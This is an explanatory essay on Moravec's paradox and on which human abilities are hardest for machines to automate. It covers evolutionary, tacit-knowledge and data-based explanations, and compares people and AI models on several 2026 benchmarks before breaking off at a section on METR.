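# Which Human Abilities Are Hardest to Automate, and How Human-Level AI Should Be Defined

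## What does it mean for an ability to be hard to automate?

Automating an ability means building a machine that gets the results a person gets by using that ability. Computers have taken over many human abilities since the 1940s, though in an order that few people would have guessed. The IBM 650, first delivered in December 1954, could multiply two ten-digit numbers into a twenty-digit product (IBM, 1955). *The IBM 650 Magnetic Drum Calculator* (da Cruz) gives the time for one multiplication as about 13 thousandths of a second.

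Hardly anyone can do that sum in their head, but nearly everyone can draw a box round each cat in a photograph, which computers couldn't do as well as people until the 2010s. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) uses this contrast to illustrate an old observation among AI researchers that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines.

This history raises two questions. The first is which human abilities machines still can't match at the end of 2026, now that they write fluent prose and prove theorems. The second is what a machine would have to do to count as "human-level", when it may be far better than people at one task and far worse at another. Both questions depend on everyday words, especially "hard", that have several meanings.

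### Hard to do, hard to build, expensive to run

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person, even though children learn the method at school, because it takes a hundred small multiplications and few people can keep track of them all without paper. The school method was enough for a machine with a reliable memory. IBM conceded in publicity quoted by da Cruz that "any schoolboy can perform any operation done by the calculator"; the company was selling speed and economy.

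The reverse is true of finding cats in pictures. A small child can point to them, but for decades engineers did not know how to build a machine that could. On a standard test from 2010, a popular detection program of the older type scored 27.0 out of 100 for cats. The score rises as a program finds more of the cats and falls when it draws boxes where there is no cat. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, late 2013) reported 69.9 on the same test. This was a large improvement, but the program still failed to box many of the cats correctly.

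A task can also be hard to automate because running an existing machine costs more than paying a person. *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) gives the example of Nissan, which used industrial robots heavily in its Japanese car plants but far more sparingly in India, though it had the same technology available in both countries. Indian wages were about a tenth of Japanese wages, so it was cheaper to employ people in India. The same comparison applied to the IBM 650, which rented for $3,200 a month when "computer" was still a word for a person who did calculations.

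An automated system can also take a long time to run. The cat detector built by Girshick and colleagues needed 13 seconds per picture on a graphics processor, so one second of film at 25 frames per second would have taken over five minutes.

Arguments about whether AI "can" do something are usually about what engineers know how to build. Whether an employer will then use the machine depends on cost, and can change without any new invention.

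### Tasks, abilities and jobs

A task is a piece of work whose result somebody can judge, such as reconciling an account or reading a chest scan. An ability is a capacity that many tasks draw on, such as memory, vision, or a sense of what others are feeling. A job is a set of tasks that an employer hires one person to do and be responsible for. Autor makes a similar distinction between tasks and what he calls skills, and points out that skills produce nothing until a worker applies them to a task.

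The distinction matters because researchers test machines on tasks, while public conclusions tend to be about abilities or jobs. Radiology is the best-known example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ten years later the United States had about 10 per cent more radiologists and still had a shortage. Hinton has since explained that his forecast was only about image analysis, which is a task within the job. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures by hand. Cheaper and faster imaging has also given them more scans to read.

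Radiology isn't a clean test of whether a task is hard to automate. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, so the rules keep a person in the task that was supposed to disappear. The longer historical record is better evidence. Bessen (2016, *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*) followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census up to 2010. Many had disappeared, some because demand declined (boarding-house keepers) and some because their technology became obsolete (telegraph operators). Only one, the elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because a machine took over the work.

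Bessen's explanation is that automation of a job is nearly always partial, and partial automation can raise employment. During the nineteenth century, machines took over more than 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. The number of weavers rose because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and every yard still needed some human labour.

Partial automation can also destroy jobs. Desktop publishing moved typesetters' work to graphic designers, and employment among American travel agents is more than 60 per cent below its peak around 2000. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that the outcome depends on how costly it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. *The task is not the job*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Silicon Continent, applies this idea to particular occupations. Booking flights was easy to separate from the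 rest of a travel agent's job, but an accountant's spreadsheet work is harder to separate from interpreting the tax law for a particular client, signing the audit and carrying the legal risk. The US government projects that employment of accountants will grow by 5 per cent over the decade to 2034, while employment of bookkeeping clerks, whose work is mostly record-keeping, will fall by 6 per cent.

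Automating one task can also change the rest of the job. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* warns against treating a job as a checklist of tasks to cross off, because the remaining tasks may grow or change character, and new ones may appear. None of this shows that jobs are safe, since Bessen was describing the past and allowed that future AI might automate whole occupations. But the claim that a machine can do a job needs separate evidence from the claim that it can do one of the job's tasks.

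### Written rules and learned behaviour

The IBM 650 is a good example of the older kind of machine because its workings are easy to follow. It did only what somebody had written out beforehand as a list of ten-digit instructions. In each instruction, two digits named the operation, four gave the data's location on the drum, and four gave the location of the next instruction. The instruction 65 0059 0003 cleared the adding unit, put in the number from location 0059, and sent the machine to location 0003. The instruction there, 15 0060 0004, added the number from location 0060 and sent the machine to 0004. Two more instructions stored the total and punched it into a card.

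Such a program can also make choices. In IBM's payroll example, the firm doesn't want to take voluntary deductions from workers who earn less than some minimum. The program subtracts the minimum from each worker's earnings, and if the result is negative, the machine jumps to a different set of instructions. This works because somebody in the payroll office can state the rule. Nobody has managed to write down a rule of that sort for identifying which parts of a photograph show cats.

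A neural network avoids the problem. It is a long series of multiplications and additions that turns one set of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture, into another, such as scores for "cat" and "dog". The multipliers, known as parameters or weights, start out random, so the first scores are worthless. During training, the computer runs a labelled picture through the network and measures how far the scores are from the right answer. It works out whether a slightly larger or smaller value for each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts each one a little in that direction. It repeats these steps with many more pictures. The network that revived the method in 2012 was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs.

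Girshick and colleagues built their cat detector on top of such a network. For each photograph, their program proposed about 2,000 regions that might contain an object, stretched or squeezed each to the same size, and ran it through the network, which reduced it to 4,096 numbers. A simple classifier, also trained on examples, turned those numbers into a score for each kind of object, and a last step discarded regions that overlapped a higher-scoring one. The researchers found units in the network that responded to people, text or arrays of dots, although no one had designed them to do so.

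Strictly speaking, a trained network also follows rules, millions of small arithmetical ones, on ordinary computer hardware, but its behaviour comes from weights shaped by data. If the payroll program gets a deduction wrong, an engineer can find and correct the faulty line, whereas a network that mistakes a cat for a cushion has no such line to correct. Some systems combine the two approaches. Older cat detectors, for example, used measurements that people had designed, such as how many edges run in each direction, and learned only how to weigh them.

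A language model is a neural network of this kind for text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word fragment from everything before it. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label them. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The model produces a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input. This repeats until the work is done or something stops it.

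### Benchmarks and the people behind the baseline

A benchmark gives different machines the same test questions and scores them by the same rule. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on that test, and it depends heavily on who those people are. ImageNet, the contest that did most to establish neural networks in computer vision, illustrates this. Programs had to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong only if the correct category was not among the program's five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 2.25 per cent in 2017, compared with about 5 per cent for a trained human.

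That "trained human" was one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that untrained people did badly, mostly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the contest's organisers relied on two annotators who had practised. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more at roughly a minute each and got 5.1 per cent wrong. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0 per cent wrong. Both were wrong on 2.4 per cent of the 204 images that they had both labelled.

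Each of those figures gives a different date for "human-level" object recognition. The contest's winner was already below 12.0 per cent in 2013. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported 4.94 per cent in February 2015, beating the 5.1 per cent figure, and 2015 is the date usually given. The combined pair's 2.4 per cent was not beaten until 2017, though that figure comes from few images and allows people two attempts.

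Matching a person's score also doesn't mean that a program has the same abilities. The organisers compared the practised annotator's mistakes with those of Google's winning program of 2014. More than a third of the human errors, but only 7 per cent of the program's, came from confusing similar animals, in a test with over 120 kinds of dog. About a fifth of the program's errors involved objects that were very small or thin in the picture, such as an ant on a flower stem. The annotator made no errors of this kind. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warns that its result does not make machine vision better than human vision in general, since machines still failed on everyday objects that people recognise easily.

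### Abilities in the order machines reached them

The dates below mark different kinds of events (a product, two matches, a test score, a reading experiment and a proof), so the gaps between them don't measure anything.

- **Arithmetic, 1954.** IBM delivers the 650. Faster and costlier electronic calculators already existed, but this one sold in large numbers.
- **Draughts, 1994.** Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, takes the man-machine world title when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdraws through illness.
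- **Chess, 1997.** IBM's Deep Blue beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games.
- **Object recognition, 2015.** A neural network passes the practised annotator on ImageNet.
- **Fluent text, 2020.** OpenAI's language model GPT-3 writes short news articles that readers can tell from human ones only about half the time, no better than guessing.
- **Research mathematics, 2026.** On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, found with Anthropic's language model Claude.

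That proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported four more checks that found no errors. The checkers are programs that follow explicit rules, as the 650's program did. Claude, which helped to find the proof, is a learned system, and nobody could have written out the rules it used.

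## Why were calculation and chess easy when seeing and moving were hard?

A chess program of the 1970s, like the IBM 650's payroll program, followed steps that somebody had written out. The rules of chess fit on a page, so a programmer can make the machine list every legal move, then every reply to each move, then every reply to those, until it has a tree of possible games. The program scores the position at the end of each branch, for instance by counting the pieces on each side. It then works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their best move, and picks the move that leads to the best outcome.

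The method needs no insight into how people play, but the trees are enormous. Nilsson (2010) calculates that a tree with ten options at each step and twenty steps of look-ahead has more than 100 billion billion positions. A machine that examined a billion a second would need over 3,000 years. If rules of thumb cut the ten options to four, the total falls to roughly a trillion, and the same machine would finish in under half an hour. The best programs of 1975 searched about a million positions per move, according to Newell (1983). They still lost to strong players, and in 1978 David Levy won a ten-year-old bet by defeating the reigning computer champion, CHESS 4.7. But programmers had an obvious way to improve their programs, by searching more positions and wasting less of the search.

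Robot builders had no such recipe. A good camera picture reaches a computer as about a million numbers, and nothing marks which of them belong to a chair. *Robots That Rove* (1984), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, describes the Stanford Cart he worked on, a camera on wheels controlled by a mainframe computer. The cart moved a metre at a time, and the computer spent about 15 minutes processing images before each move. Crossing a large room took around five hours, which was also how long the batteries lasted. Yet as early as 1956, according to Minsky's *Why People Think Computers Can't*, a program had proved theorems in logic that college students found hard.

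### The first statements of the paradox

Allen Newell, who helped write that 1956 program, described the idea in 1983 as a mistake other people were making. His history describes two groups of researchers. One worked on recognising patterns, often with networks modelled on nerve cells. The other, which became the AI community, wrote programs that manipulated symbols, and regarded recognition as intellectually trivial compared with games and theorems. From this, Newell wrote, "a myth grew up" that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals were very difficult. He did not test the myth, but he suggested another explanation for the division, that each group had taken up the tasks that suited its tools. On that view, chess would be easy for symbolic programs without being easy in itself.

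Moravec thought the difference was real. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. That sentence gave Moravec's paradox its name.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was more interested in why this surprised people. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," he wrote in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). One of his examples is a child building a tower of blocks, who knows not to make it taller using blocks that are already in it. Nobody knows exactly how the mind does this, though it seems too obvious to need explaining. Minsky thought conscious attention is engaged mainly when other mental processes fail. People therefore notice simple processes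 that go wrong more than complicated ones that run smoothly, which makes them unreliable judges of which abilities are simple.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth remarked that AI had succeeded at essentially everything that requires "thinking" but failed at most of what people and animals do "without thinking". This overstated what the programs of the time could do, since none could plan a scientific investigation or argue a case in court.

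### What Moravec meant by "easy"

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) rated the average computer as a million times better than a person at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. He put "very narrow areas of rational thought", such as chess and proving theorems, in between, at about human level. He did not count reasoning about everyday life as easy for computers, so his claim was narrower than the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa.

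Moravec called a task "easy" if it needs little computation, however hard it feels to the person doing it. He estimated in 1984 that one hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, rewired as an adding machine, could add a thousand numbers a second, and that the whole brain, rewired the same way, would outperform an average computer of the time by a factor of 100,000. On this view, people are slow at sums because the brain is badly organised for them.

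Moravec believed that the brain was well organised for seeing, and tried to work out how much computing it did. The eye handles about ten images a second, and he assumed the visual part of the brain did a thousand times as much work on each image as one basic operation of the retina. That makes 10,000 retinal operations a second, when a typical computer needed two minutes for one. He concluded that computers were 100,000 times too slow for human vision and a million times too slow for the work of a whole brain. He had converted 10,000 operations a second to 3 million an hour, but the correct figure is 36 million, so the shortfall should be about twelve times larger. Because he expected computers to become a thousand times faster for the same money every decade, the correction adds less than four years to his forecast.

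The popular version also leaves out Moravec's forecast that the gap would close. In 1984 he expected this to happen within about twenty years, and in 1991 within fifty. His 1991 forecast was that robots would learn from experience in the 2010s, simulate their surroundings in the 2020s, and reason about the world in the 2030s. He put general reasoning last because he thought reasoning programs needed clean, organised information, which only a machine that could already perceive its surroundings could supply.

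John McCarthy, who had been Moravec's adviser, thought AI lacked ideas more than computing power. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power. Moravec later answered in *Ripples and Puddles* that existing hardware might be enough for reasoning, but that the idea was "preposterous for sensing", because the eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

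The history of computer vision mostly supports Moravec on this point. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that researchers had most of the scientific ideas behind modern neural networks in the 1980s, but the breakthrough of about 2012 required graphics processors. Moravec didn't foresee that neural networks would be the method, however. In 1991 he listed them among the fads that produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems.

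### Evolution, and Erdil's calculation

Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain for these tasks. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, too recent for selection to have improved it much. Engineers therefore find it harder to match human vision, which is extremely refined, than human arithmetic, which is makeshift.

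Erdil finds this explanation incomplete, because a skill's age doesn't always predict how hard it is to automate. Basic communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange information with each other far faster than people do. He tries to identify which human abilities evolution has actually optimised, starting by estimating how much computing a brain does.

The brain has about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Erdil treats each firing of a synapse as roughly equal to one multiplication and addition in an artificial network. The estimate then runs:

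- 10¹⁴ synapses, each firing 1 to 100 times a second, give 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second.
- Over 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on rough estimates. Moravec's 1991 estimate for the whole brain, which he scaled up from the retina, was 10¹³ operations a second, while Erdil's figures range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶.

Erdil then asks where the brain's skills are stored. If each synapse holds one byte, the brain holds 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Erdil gives 400 megabytes, which is too low, but the error doesn't change the conclusion, because the brain's 100 terabytes are still more than 130,000 times larger.

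A genome of that size can't list the strength of every connection in the brain. Erdil infers that it specifies the brain's architecture, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and that a person's experience sets the connection strengths. Evolution is therefore more like an engineer who designs a network and decides how to train it than like the training itself. Much skill could still be inborn, since a short set of instructions can generate a large and intricate pattern. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth.

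Erdil reckoned that by late 2024 the leading AI systems used at least as much computation as a brain and far more data. If their learning methods had been as good as the brain's, they would have been better than people at everything. Since they weren't, the brain must have better methods for at least some tasks. It doesn't have better methods for every task, because a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately.

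Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be greatest in abilities that are evolutionarily old and where doing better greatly improved survival or reproduction. Age matters because selection is slow, and even antibiotic resistance in laboratory bacteria can take hundreds of generations to spread. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while research mathematics meets neither. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from communicating well with others that can't understand it, so there was little pressure to improve it until human culture began developing rapidly.

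### Why an optimised skill looks easy

Erdil also proposes that we can recognise an optimised ability, without knowing its evolutionary history, by how little people differ in it. When a trait matters a great deal for survival, selection tends to remove the inferior versions, leaving people much alike. For example, nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, whereas one person could plausibly produce ten times as much mathematical research as another.

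This would explain why the paradox seems surprising. People judge a task's difficulty by comparing themselves, or the average person, with the best. That gap is large in chess, so chess seems hard, while walking across a room and picking up a cup seems easy because nearly everyone can do it. Erdil thinks the true order of difficulty is the reverse of what people assume, with muscle control hardest, then language, then chess.

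He therefore predicts that the wider the gap between typical and best performers with equal training, the earlier machines should take over a task. Based on this rule and the availability of data, he expected early automation of the abstract parts of mathematics and science, along with software engineering, novels, music and digital art. He expected the work of surgeons, plumbers and car mechanics to be automated later. Teachers and pharmacists don't belong in that later group, even though they work in person, because their jobs require little dexterity.

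The weak point of Erdil's rule is that people can also perform alike because a task is simple. Almost any adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and so can a very short program. Small differences between people are evidence of an optimised skill only if we have another reason to think the task needs a lot of computation, as Moravec's retina estimate suggests for vision. Erdil offers the rule as one signal among several.

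### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Another explanation, which doesn't depend on an ability's age, is that programmers can only write out steps that somebody can state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a friend's face without being able to say how they do it. Such tacit knowledge is therefore hard to program.

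In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane based a theory of the labour market on this obstacle. They called a task routine if people can express it as explicit rules, and argued that computers would replace workers in those tasks. In non-routine tasks, which depend on tacit knowledge, computers would either help workers or make little difference. They classed bookkeeping and repetitive assembly as routine, and truck driving, medical diagnosis and legal writing as non-routine. Cleaning an office is also non-routine in this sense, even though it is repetitive and familiar, because no list of rules covers every room and every mess.

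In an exchange on a site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec said that his fellow AI researchers Newell and McCarthy, and their followers, had made "a giant mistake" in hoping to reach full intelligence by drawing only on "the conscious surface of human thought". He thought that most of what people know is unconscious.

Tacit knowledge explains some cases that evolution does not. Chess is too recent for a master's feeling for a promising position to have evolved, yet masters still can't fully put that feeling into words. Programmers worked around this by having the machine search far more positions than a master would consider, which was possible because the rules of chess are explicit.

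This is probably the best of the explanations for machines built before about 2010, but it works much less well for machines that learn. The cat detector described earlier learned from labelled pictures, so nobody had to state what makes a cat look like a cat. Machines can now also drive, which is a standard example of a non-routine task. Narayanan points out that driverless cars and trucks are already on the roads, and considers the cars much safer than human drivers.

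### Recorded examples and automatic scores

Learning systems need data. People have recorded vast amounts of writing, computer code and photographs, but almost nothing about how hard their fingers press on a sleeve while folding a shirt. A network can be trained on more writing, code or photographs than any person sees in a lifetime, and Erdil argues that this can make up for a worse method of learning. He expects software engineering to be automated early, partly because sites such as GitHub hold so much code, and senior management to be harder to automate, because there is little good data on how executives make decisions.

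A shortage of data would also limit how much a machine could learn. Narayanan suggests that a machine can't quickly become superhuman at medical reasoning because it is limited, as doctors are, by what medicine has found out so far.

A system can learn without human examples if a program can score its attempts. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Chess suits this method well because a computer can recognise whether each game ended in a win, a loss or a draw. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero trained for a day by playing against itself, then beat the best existing chess program in a hundred-game match without losing a game. The method also suits mathematics when proofs are written in Lean or a similar language, because a program can check them.

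By contrast, as Narayanan points out, a machine can't write millions of legal arguments and get immediate, accurate feedback on which were good. Courts decide slowly, and the better argument sometimes loses.

Data and automatic scoring can to some extent replace each other. AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games because the rules allowed every game it played to be scored automatically. The first fluent language models learned to write from text alone, without anyone scoring their output. Tasks that lack both data and automatic scoring should be the hardest for present methods, regardless of how long ago the abilities they require evolved.

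### Surgery, legal argument and small talk

All four explanations account for the early success of calculation, so it isn't evidence for one over the others. Their predictions differ more for other kinds of work.

| Explanation | Surgery | Legal argument | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, in Erdil's version | Hard | Easy | Fairly easy |
| Tacit knowledge | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Recorded data | Hard while recordings are scarce | Easy | Easy in writing |
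| Automatic scoring | Hard, except for some steps | Hard | Hard |

Both explanations imply that surgery is hard to automate, but they imply different remedies. If it is hard because the human hand and eye are the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, engineers need much better learning methods or an overwhelming amount of data. If it is hard only because data is missing, hospitals could help a lot by recording operations in detail, including the forces on the instruments. Automatic scoring would help with some steps sooner than others. A camera can check at once whether a stitch has closed a wound, but the patient's recovery takes weeks and depends on many things besides the surgeon.

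The evolutionary account could have supported either prediction about small talk. Erdil classes language as recent and lightly optimised, so on that view it is unsurprising that machines can chat. But friendly conversation also involves guessing what another person wants and whether they are bored, and social animals have been doing something like that for a very long time. The data explanation more clearly predicts that at least written chat would be easy to automate, because the internet contains so much of it. Machines began producing fluent text in 2020, although nobody could have written down rules for good conversation or a formula for scoring it.

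The explanations are most evenly split on legal argument. It is abstract, recent in evolutionary terms, and recorded in bulk, so the explanations based on evolution and data both suggest early automation. But its skills are partly tacit and its results are hard to check, which suggests later automation. If language models come to judge the strength of a case as well as experienced lawyers do, the lack of automatic scoring will have mattered less than Narayanan supposes.

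Mathematics has already provided one such test, with a mixed result. Nilsson observed that mathematicians would credit their success to intuition, judgement and experience, which nobody had managed to give to a computer. Claude helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, which is evidence against tacit knowledge as a lasting barrier. The proof fits Erdil's forecast of December 2024, but it fits the automatic-scoring explanation equally well, because mathematics is a skill humans developed recently and a computer can check the results.

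### Does reasoning rest on the older skills?

Narayanan doubts that the pattern is real, since researchers may overlook tasks that don't fit it. He also objects to the evolutionary explanation. He suggests that even if reasoning is new, it may depend on everything animal brains learned to do before it, so there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the rest. If so, the recent origin of reasoning doesn't make it easy to automate, because an engineer would have to reproduce the older abilities too.

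He presents this as speculation, but the record of early AI gives it some support. Moravec admired STRIPS, a program that planned the actions of a robot called Shakey. Shakey's world consisted of clean walls and a few large, smooth blocks, and programs of this kind failed outside such closed settings. In a story Nilsson tells, McCarthy told the medical program MYCIN that a male patient had undergone amniocentesis, a test carried out in pregnancy, and MYCIN accepted this because it had rules about disease but no information about what a man is.

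Moravec had already conceded much of this. In *Mind Children* he called reasoning a thin "veneer" that works only because much older, unconscious knowledge supports it, and *Ripples and Puddles* describes manual office procedures as resting on social instincts, which rest on perception and movement. Unlike Narayanan, he thinks the top layer is easy to build once something else supplies the lower ones.

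The best reply to Narayanan is that the lower layers needn't come from a body. Language models have learned a great deal of common sense from text, including the fact that men don't get pregnant. One even helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so reasoning at the highest level evidently doesn't require a machine to see and move first.

Narayanan could fairly answer that people with eyes and hands wrote the text the models learned from, so the models use the results of the older skills without having acquired them. He could add that formal proof is the most closed kind of domain, so his objection still applies to open-ended work such as law or running a company. But the obstacles he names there are poor feedback and limited knowledge of the world. These also hold back human reasoners and, by his own account, have nothing to do with biology.

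## Is what is easy for people really hard for machines?

All the explanations of Moravec's paradox assume that there is a pattern to explain. Narayanan's main complaint in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026) was that nobody had ever checked. A test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, and plot one against the other. This is simple in principle, but choosing the sample is difficult.

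Narayanan sorts tasks into a two-by-two grid, by whether they are easy or hard for people and for machines, and points out that the famous examples come from only two of the cells. Playing football is easy for people and hard for machines. It makes a good research problem because people prove that it can be done. Searching the web is hard for people and easy for machines, which makes it a good product. The other two cells are huge but attract little interest. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both, and programmers handle thousands of such tasks without comment. Predicting share prices or next year's hit songs is hard for both, so most serious researchers leave such problems alone. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what AI researchers find worth working on and can't predict which problems will turn out to be hard.

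A similar argument is that people overestimate how often what is easy for them is hard for machines, and vice versa, because they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. A computer that beats the world chess champion but can't pick up the pieces is easy to remember, while the fact that children and pocket calculators can both add two and three is less memorable. On this view, how hard a task is for people has little to do with how hard it is for machines.

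Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose there are 100 tasks, spread evenly over the grid.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 25 | 25 |
| **Hard for people** | 25 | 25 |

A correlation runs from −1, when two things always go opposite ways, to 1, when they always go together. For a grid like this one, it is the product of the two cells where people and machines agree, minus the product of the two cells where they disagree, all divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Here that is (25 × 25 − 25 × 25) ÷ 2,500, or zero. Discarding the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both changes the result to (0 − 625) ÷ 625, or −1, so leaving tasks out is enough to create a perfect paradox. Discarding only 20 of the 25 tasks in each of those cells still gives −0.67.

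The same thing happens if most tasks are either easy for both people and machines or hard for both. With 40 tasks in each of those two cells and 10 in each of the other two, the true correlation is 0.6, but leaving out the tasks in the first two cells again produces −1. A list of striking examples would therefore look the same whether the paradox was true or false.

This is a good reason to distrust the examples, but it doesn't show that the paradox is wrong. The choice of tasks can also bias the result the other way, since a tester could produce a positive correlation by adding thousands of trivial tasks. There is no natural list of all tasks, so any single correlation depends on the sample as well as the machines. The useful tests take tasks that somebody chose for another purpose and then measure how difficult they are for both people and machines.

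### Children and picture tests

Moravec compared computers with a one-year-old. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. The six multiple-choice tasks covered vocabulary, understanding sentences, mathematics, stories about what characters believe and feel, picture patterns with a missing piece, and mental rotation, which requires telling a turned copy of a shape from a mirror image.

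The children did not all see the same questions, because the software chose harder ones for abler children. The researchers therefore estimated an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question. In its simplest form, before any allowance for guessing, their model is

P(correct) = e^(θ − δ) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of getting it right, and a child whose ability is two units higher has an 88 per cent chance. The researchers could use these estimates to work out how the children would have scored on every question, including those they never saw.

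Across the six tasks, what was harder for children was also harder for models. The better a model was overall, the more closely its pattern of scores followed the children's, but even the commercial models matched the children less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other. Most of this gap came from vocabulary, where the models did very well, and mental rotation, where every model scored at about chance.

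Within a single task, agreement was usually positive but weak. Children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate, while models did better with solid ones.

The correlation is based on only six tasks, and the scores are already dated because the newest models tested were GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash. Mental rotation isn't beyond machines in general, since Tan and colleagues note that networks built specially for it do well. The picture-pattern results are harder to reconcile with Moravec's view. Such patterns are a staple of intelligence tests, which he listed among the things that are comparatively easy for computers, yet the best models did poorly on them too.

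### Puzzles that reverse the answer

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, mainly studied which of several correct answers people and models choose, but they also measured the difficulty of 100 puzzles. They used 20 puzzles of each of five kinds: sudoku, Minesweeper, placing rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another, finding the shortest path through a maze, and using arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24.

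The puzzles were simple enough for nearly everyone to solve, so the researchers measured effort. They timed how long people took to reach a correct answer and counted the tokens, or word fragments, that the models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) produced while reasoning their way to one.

Within each type of puzzle, those that were harder for people were generally harder for models too. The average correlations were between 0.59 and 0.72, about as high as those between different models. Across all 100 puzzles, however, the correlations between people and models were negative, ranging from −0.51 to −0.32.

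Both results can be true at once. A person might take 60 and 80 seconds on two sums and 10 and 20 seconds on two mazes, while a model uses 100 and 200 tokens on the sums and 900 and 1,000 on the mazes. Within each pair, the puzzle that takes the person longer also uses more of the model's tokens. But across all four puzzles, the model uses the fewest tokens on the sums, which take the person longest. Something like this happened in the study, where arithmetic was the hardest kind of puzzle for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest kind for the models and easier than average for people.

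Of all these tests, this result comes closest to confirming the paradox, and the contrast is the classic one between calculation and finding one's way. But arithmetic and mazes account for much of the reversal, and a different choice of five puzzles might have removed it. Seconds and tokens are also different measures. The agreement among puzzles of one kind is more reliable, because it appears with all three models and doesn't depend on how many mazes the researchers included.

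### Long and short work on a computer

The XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 longer computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence scattered across emails, bank records and an earlier report. Two annotators timed each task, and the researchers measured human difficulty by the estimated time a skilled person would need. Models were scored from 0 to 1 on each task, with credit for partial progress. The researchers called a task hard for agents if the average score of five models was below 0.3, and easy if it was above 0.7.

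Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76.3 per cent were hard for the agents. The share fell to 57.4 per cent for tasks of between half an hour and two hours, and to 44.4 per cent for tasks under half an hour. Tasks that take people longer were again more often hard for agents, but only 11.1 per cent of the tasks under half an hour were easy for them.

The 11.1 per cent figure needs care because it may represent a single task. The percentages fit a split of 9 short, 61 medium and 38 long tasks. The best agent also fully completed only 20.6 per cent of the whole benchmark, so its low scores on short tasks partly reflect poor performance overall.

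The reasons for the failures are more informative than the percentages. In one booking task, an advertisement drifts around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is, and clicks where the button used to be. Agents also had trouble checking a video they had edited because they saw it only as occasional still images. These tasks are quick for people because human eyes and hands work continuously, an advantage that a time-based measure can't capture.

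### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, bases the best-known measure of AI progress on how long tasks take people. This method would not work if the popular version of the paradox were true.

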